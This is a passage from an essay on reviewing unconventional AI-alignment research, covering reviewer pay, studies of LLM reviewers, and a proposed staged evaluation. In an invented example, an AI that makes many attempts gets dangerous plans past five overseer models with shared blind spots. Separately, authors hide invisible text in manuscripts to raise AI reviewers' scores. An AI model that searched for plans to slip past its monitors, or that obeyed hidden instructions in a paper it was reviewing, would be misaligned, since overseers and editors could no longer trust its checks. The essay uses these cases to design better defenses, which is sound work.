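ODYSSEY paid less, at $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 for a reviewer abstract. A paper cost about $850 to review, with an average of two and a half reviews at about $300 each. The journal thinks an average of about $3,000 per paper would be reasonable, which is still small compared with the $50,000 to $200,000 it estimates a typical US research paper costs to produce.

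The formula works badly for dense papers because it bases pay on length, while much of their difficulty comes from what they leave out. The last row of the table shows what a reviewer would have earned for Perelman's three papers, which took three teams years to write out in full.

Less extreme cases have the same problem. One of Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results of one MIRI paper. If that means 80 hours and the paper has 20 pages, a standard review submitted at the deadline pays about $6 an hour, compared with $50 an hour for reviewing a paper of the same length in ten hours. Careful reviewers of the dense paper would probably also miss the speed bonus.

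The organisers recognise that editors on a budget may prefer short papers, and they think this can be appropriate because longer papers take reviewers more time. That's true of papers written in a similar style, but the formula also gives authors a reason to cut examples and explanations, which makes a paper cheaper to review and harder to understand. Authors could also move proofs to an appendix, where reviewers would have to check them for no extra money. The organisers have suggested adjusting the page count in such cases, and elsewhere in the plan they mention that pay could depend on difficulty. It would be simpler for an editor to estimate the hours a paper needs and pay for those.

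Payment will also attract some reviewers more than others. Government researchers, including those at the UK's AI Security Institute, often can't accept it, and some foreign students can't either. The journal plans to let them direct the payment to a charity, but admits that this is a much weaker incentive.

### How the journal plans to use AI

The Alignment Journal intends to let authors and reviewers use language models, and to hold them responsible for the results. It is concentrating its own development on tools that they couldn't easily replicate:

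- **Checks before review.** A model looks for mistakes that an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two, such as a false statement or a faulty inference. If this proves accurate enough, the journal may send flagged papers straight back to their authors, who could resubmit after considering the criticisms.
- **Warning signs.** Editors may also see the results of plagiarism checks and AI-text detectors. These would prompt a closer look but would not be grounds for rejection.
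- **Finding reviewers.** A model suggests people with relevant expertise, including some that the editor has never heard of.
- **Extra reports.** The journal may buy specialised AI reviews, which can cost $30 to $50 per paper. Human reviewers would see them only after submitting their own first reports, so that the AI's opinion doesn't influence them too early.

Finding reviewers may be the most useful of these for idiosyncratic proposals. Existing software often learns which topics are related from citations, so it won't connect two groups that study the same thing under different names and never cite each other. A language model might match an infra-Bayesian paper, which uses a version of credal sets, with a specialist in imprecise probability who has never visited LessWrong. A bad suggestion does little harm because the editor can ignore it. The journal has had some positive reports from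 people who tried the tool, but it hasn't shown that the suggestions lead to better reviews.

The checks before review could do more harm. A model might flag an unfamiliar definition as an error, and an editor who doesn't know the theory might agree. Using the tool to ask authors about undefined terms and missing steps would be safer than returning their papers automatically.

### Whether the journal can judge unusual theories

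Kosoy's place on the board means that at least one senior editor can recognise good work in an unfamiliar style. Christiano and Murfet have also developed research programmes that few outsiders know well. But people who know a theory best often have a stake in its success. If a student of Kosoy's submitted a paper on infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy should leave the decision to someone else, and the other editors would have to find reviewers without relying on Kosoy's judgment. The draft plan left the policy on conflicts of interest open, but said that editors would normally invite at most one of the reviewers an author suggests, which would stop a small circle from reviewing only its own work.

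There may be enough reviewers for a few papers. The organisers suggest that researchers could spend up to a quarter of their time reviewing. If the eight people in active agent foundations organisations each spent a tenth of a 2,000-hour year reviewing, they would have 1,600 hours. At two and a half reviews per paper, that is enough for 32 papers a year if each review takes 20 hours, or eight if each takes 80. Reviewers from neighbouring fields could raise these numbers, though many would first have to learn why the results matter for alignment.

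Rejected authors would get detailed private criticism, but the public would learn much less. Only accepted papers get a reviewer abstract. Authors who can't agree with the reviewers on its wording can withdraw the paper, and the journal then publishes nothing. Because manuscripts under review are visible on the homepage, people could notice that one had never appeared in the journal, but they wouldn't know whether the reviewers had found a false theorem, an irrelevant one, or a paper they couldn't follow. Under a tentative plan, reviewers could adapt their comments and post them publicly. If they do this for rejected papers too, anyone considering reading one could see the reviewers' comments first.

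## Designing a better evaluation

The Alignment Journal, like the prizes and grant panels before it, relies on experts to judge work sensibly once they have read it. Two large experiments have measured how often separate groups of experts agree about the same papers.

### How often two committees agree

NeurIPS is one of the largest machine-learning conferences. In 2014 its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two committees independently judge the same submissions, about a tenth of the total. The 2021 chairs repeated this with a larger sample, without telling the reviewers. The table combines figures from Cortes and Lawrence's *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues' *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

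| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Expected disagreement if both chose at random | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About half | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 15% |

The committees did better than chance, but not by much, and they agreed least about the best papers. In 2021, one set of committees picked 29 of the papers for talks or other special attention and the other set picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A process that tries to find the few best proposals will therefore be more arbitrary than one that only removes the worst.

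Few of these disagreements seem to have been about definite mistakes. The 2021 organisers accepted any paper that either committee wanted unless it had a fatal flaw, and they turned down only four because of such flaws. But reviewers who don't check a proof can't disagree about whether it's correct, so some papers probably had mistakes that neither committee noticed.

Cortes and Lawrence also tracked citations of the 2014 papers. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no relation to how often other researchers cited the paper over the next seven years. Among 680 rejected papers they traced, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure, especially for an agenda with three researchers, who have few opportunities to cite each other.

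The evidence on whether reviewers mark down new ideas is mixed. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues ran a grant competition at a university, assigned evaluators to proposals at random, and reported in 2016 that highly novel proposals got lower scores. Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues found the opposite in 2022 for papers submitted to 49 journals. The most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. Both teams measured novelty by unusual combinations of familiar things, such as keywords or cited journals. A proposal about "ultracontributions" is new in a different way, so we can infer little from either result about how reviewers would treat it.

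### Language models as reviewers

Language models already review papers in large numbers. AAAI, another big AI conference, gave each of the 22,977 papers in its 2026 review one clearly labelled AI review, in addition to the human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that this took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. They and two other teams also tested how many known errors AI systems could find:

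| System | Errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI's system | 144 planted errors of correctness | 76% |
| AAAI's system | 154 planted errors about significance | 45% |
| Google's Paper Assistant Tool | 29 real errors in mathematics and computer science | 90% |
| The same Google model, asked once | The same 29 errors | 55% |
| Four models that Hamroun tested | One planted flaw in each of 200 journal articles | 17% to 60.5%, depending on the model |

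The Google figures come from *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026). The tool divides a paper into sections, spends more computing time on the harder ones, has separate AI agents check each section, and merges their reports. Asking one model many times would also find more errors, but they would be hard to pick out from the many false alarms. If each run produces ten complaints and has a 10 percent chance of finding a critical error, someone has to read about 100 complaints to find one critical error.

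False alarms are still a problem. Only 56 percent of the 124 authors who answered a survey at STOC, the theoretical computer science conference, thought the tool's feedback was mostly or entirely factual, but 12 percent said it had found a theoretical error that took them over an hour to fix. I expect more false alarms on idiosyncratic proposals, because a model may read an invented term as the nearest familiar one.

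Hamroun's models also gave different verdicts on sound papers. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had them review 200 articles that leading journals had just published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5 percent of the articles, and another did so for all of them.

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science and publishes their evaluations, which allows a closer comparison between models and people. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Pro 45 of these papers and the same instructions the experts had. Two experts' overall ratings of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.43 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none), and the model's correlation with a single expert was similar, at about 0.44. The model rated papers 6 points higher than the experts did on a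 100-point scale, avoided extreme ratings, and missed important criticisms that the experts had made of some papers.

Newer models write better reviews. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid experts and found about a third as many incorrect claims in the AI reviews. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a judge from a different AI company preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs when it could also read the paper. Three former journal editors each judged ten pairs and also mostly preferred the AI reviews.

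Adding more AI reviewers helps less than adding more people, because the models make the same mistakes. Mueller (2026) tested panels of AI reviewers on 1,404 conference submissions in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*. Eight models together scored papers only as well as two or three human reviewers, and missed 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses people had raised. This is consistent with King and Worthington, since one AI review can be better than one human review even if a second AI review adds little.

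Models also seem better at judging whether work is correct than whether it matters. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) had GPT-4o score finance papers from 2024 conferences. The model's training data ended before those conferences, so it was unlikely to know which papers journals had accepted. Its scores for correctness helped predict which papers the top journals published within two years, but its scores for originality and significance didn't. GPT-5 showed the same pattern. Both models are old, and current ones can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so the figures for finding errors are probably too low. It's less clear that models' judgment of importance has improved as much.

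Authors can try to cheat. Klotzbücher and colleagues cite an experiment in which invisible text in a manuscript raised the scores AI reviewers gave it. Converting each page to an image and reading the text back would remove most invisible instructions, but it wouldn't stop an author from learning what a model rates highly.

### A process in stages

The process below is a proposal, untested as a whole. It uses people for the judgments AI is worst at, and stops early when continuing isn't worth the money. In an invented example, Noor has spent a year on a 60-page proposal called "braided oversight", in which five AI overseers vote on every plan that a more powerful AI suggests. According to Noor's theorem, if each overseer misses one dangerous plan in ten, only one in 100,000 gets past all five.

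Everyone who works on the evaluation earns $100 an hour:

| Stage | Hours | Fee | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-page statement | – | – | The author doesn't supply one |
| Screen by two people | 1 | $100 | Both say no |
| Restatement | 12 | $1,200 | The author rejects two versions |
| Relevance check | 10 | $1,000 | A necessary assumption is hopeless |
| Proof check, with a $50 AI report | 20 | $2,050 | The author can't repair a serious gap in 60 days |
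| Paid critic, with a $500 bonus | 15 | $2,000 | The hours run out |
| Public verdict | 4 | $400 | – |
| Second look | 2 | $200 | Nothing relevant has changed |
| Total | 64 | $6,950 | |

**The statement** gives the claim, the new terms, one example a reader can check, and a result that would refute the claim. As in ARC's contest, everyone then knows what counts as a failure. Noor writes that the claim would be wrong if dangerous plans got past five real overseers much more often than once in 100,000.

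**The screen** takes two people half an hour each. One works on alignment theory and the other in a neighbouring field, so the same notation is less likely to put both off. The proposal goes through if either wants to continue, and each records a reason in a sentence or two. If Noor's proposal had failed here, the public entry would have read "not evaluated", followed by the reasons, so that nobody could mistake half an hour of reading for a refutation, as people could with Christiano's comments on Landry.

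**The restatement** is included because competent readers sometimes misread, as the three reviewers of the post about computing power did. Noor's reader writes that no AI can get a dangerous plan past the overseers more than once in 100,000 attempts. Noor replies that the theorem covers plans drawn at random, not plans that an AI has chosen to fool the overseers. The reader corrects this in a second version, which Noor accepts.

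Different reviewers do the relevance and proof checks, because few are good at both. The relevance check comes first because it's cheaper and more likely to end the evaluation. Suppose half of all proposals fail the relevance check, which costs $1,000, and 30 percent fail the proof check, which costs $2,050. Starting with relevance costs $2,025 per proposal on average, since only half go on to the proof check. Starting with the proof costs $2,750, since 70 percent go on to the relevance check.

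Noor's relevance reviewer finds two doubtful assumptions. One is that the AI doesn't search for plans that will pass. If it tried 100,000 dangerous plans, it would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. The other is that the overseers' mistakes are independent. No evidence supports this, but it's easy to test, so the evaluation continues.

The proof checker makes notes before opening the AI report, to avoid simply repeating it. The proof has a gap. A plan passes if no overseer votes against it, so it also passes if all five abstain, which Noor hadn't considered. Noor changes the rule so that a plan needs five votes in favour, which makes the theorem correct. If Noor had supplied a Lean proof, the checker would mostly have been reading the definitions at this stage.

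**The critic** gets 15 hours to attack the weakest assumption, and a bonus for finding something that changes the verdict. Noor's critic shows five existing AI overseers 1,000 plans that people have labelled dangerous. Each overseer misses about 100, as Noor assumed. But all five miss the same 20 plans, which is 2,000 times as many as the theorem predicts for independent mistakes.

**The verdict** answers the four questions separately and gives no overall score:

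| Question | Verdict of 1 June 2027 |
|---|---|
| What is the claim? | Five overseers rarely all miss a dangerous plan drawn at random |
| Is the theorem correct? | Yes, after a repair |
| Does it match the informal claim? | Not for the overseers tested, which share blind spots |
| Would it help if it were true? | Yes, if the AI can't make many attempts |
| When will someone look again? | 1 June 2029 |

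Noor can publish a reply beside it. Authors sometimes respond to this kind of review. Of 57 Unjournal evaluations that Klotzbücher and colleagues tracked, 16 received a formal written response, and at least five led to clear and substantial revisions.

**The second look** is for proposals that came too early or were unlucky in their panel. Open Philanthropy, for example, came to view MIRI more favorably within about a year. In 2029, someone will spend two hours checking whether anybody has built overseers with different blind spots. If somebody has, Noor's theorem may be worth more than it was in 2027.

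If Noor earns $100,000 a year, the whole evaluation costs 7 percent of the salary that went into the proposal and takes perhaps 25 hours of Noor's time. It pays for itself if it has more than about a 7 percent chance of saving someone else a year of work on overseers that share blind spots.

Most proposals would cost far less to evaluate. Suppose 100 authors apply, 20 proposals pass the screen, 15 get an agreed restatement, 8 pass the relevance check and 6 pass the proof check. If all 20 that passed the screen get a full verdict and a second look, the total is about 860 hours and $89,000, which is less than one author's salary for a year.

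### Objections

One objection is that the people who could do this work might achieve more with their own research. If the eight people in active agent foundations organisations did all of it, each would spend about 108 hours a year, or 5 percent of their working time. People from other fields could do many of the proof checks, and a good restatement saves later readers from starting again. But the objection would still hold if the proposals were bad enough. A funder who had paid for 200 evaluations without finding anything that experts wanted to use should probably make the screen much stricter or stop.

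A second worry is that official verdicts would entrench prevailing tastes. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly and both be wrong if, for example, both chose papers by counting references. They add that some inconsistency may be good, because it stops everyone from rejecting the same kind of work. AI could entrench prevailing tastes further. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) suggests that models' scores may match experts' partly because the models recognise topics and methods that experts already like. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) finds that reviews of the same paper have become less independent in content since language models arrived.

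Organisers can reduce the risk of screening out good proposals by letting either screener pass a proposal and by publishing disagreements instead of averaging them. They could also send a few rejected proposals through at random. These measures wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the field is so small that the same people might act as screeners, critics and authors.

Authors will also tailor their papers to the evaluation. This is partly good, since a page with a clear claim and a checkable example is useful whatever the motive. But when asked what would refute the paper, an author could name something nobody will ever find, so the critic should be free to go beyond the author's list. Authors will also run AI reviewers on their drafts, which makes a clean AI report much less informative. Suppose a draft has ten errors and a tool can find six. If the author fixes those six, the same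 tool will report nothing, although four errors remain. The proof checker should use a different tool where possible and never count a clean report as proof that the paper is right.

Finally, AI reviewers may reward fluent nonsense. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers gave higher scores to papers written by AI than to papers by people on the same topics. Human judges then read the 15 pairs in which the AI-written paper had the biggest lead. They preferred the human-written paper 57 percent of the time and the AI-written one 33 percent. That's a small sample of the most extreme cases, and the models are now out of date, but it's a good reason not to let AI give scores or make decisions here. In Noor's evaluation, the AI report only lists possible mistakes, and each one counts only if the proof checker confirms it.

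### Testing the process

The simplest test is to plant errors and see which reviewers catch them. The organisers could take 40 ten-page extracts from sound papers, with the authors' permission, and alter half of them. They might drop a condition from a theorem, add an assumption that contradicts another, or exaggerate a result in the introduction. At four hours per extract, the checks would cost $16,000. Reviewers should know in advance that some extracts contain planted errors, but not which ones.

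The undamaged half is as important as the damaged half, because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every error. The test would be fairly rough. If reviewers caught 14 of the 20 errors, their true rate could plausibly be between 48 and 85 percent. That is precise enough to distinguish a useful process from a useless one, but not to choose between two decent ones. The organisers could also add some fluent but meaningless proposals, like the theorem about even-numbered "agents", to check whether the screen rejects them.

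Planted errors can't be used to measure how many good proposals the process rejects. To estimate this, the organisers have to evaluate a random sample of the proposals that failed the screen, using new reviewers who don't know about the first decision. Putting each one through the restatement and relevance check costs $2,200. If eight rejected proposals all turned out to be worthless, as many as 31 percent of the rest could still be worth pursuing. Lowering that limit to 5 percent would take 59 proposals and about $130,000, so it would make sense to spread the sample over several years.

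A few proposals could also go to two separate panels, as at NeurIPS. If the panels disagreed about correctness, the organisers would need better proof checkers. If they disagreed only about relevance, publishing both opinions might be enough. To test whether AI help improves the reviews, the organisers could copy an experiment that NeurIPS (2026) designed, which randomly assigns a reviewer to work on a given paper alone, with a language model, or with a model and structured guidance.

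Reviewers could also make predictions, as Soares did before the MIRI reviews. Each would give a probability that an independent team will have used the proposal by the second look. Anyone could then check whether about one in five of the proposals given a 20 percent chance had been used, and funders would learn which reviewers to pay next time.
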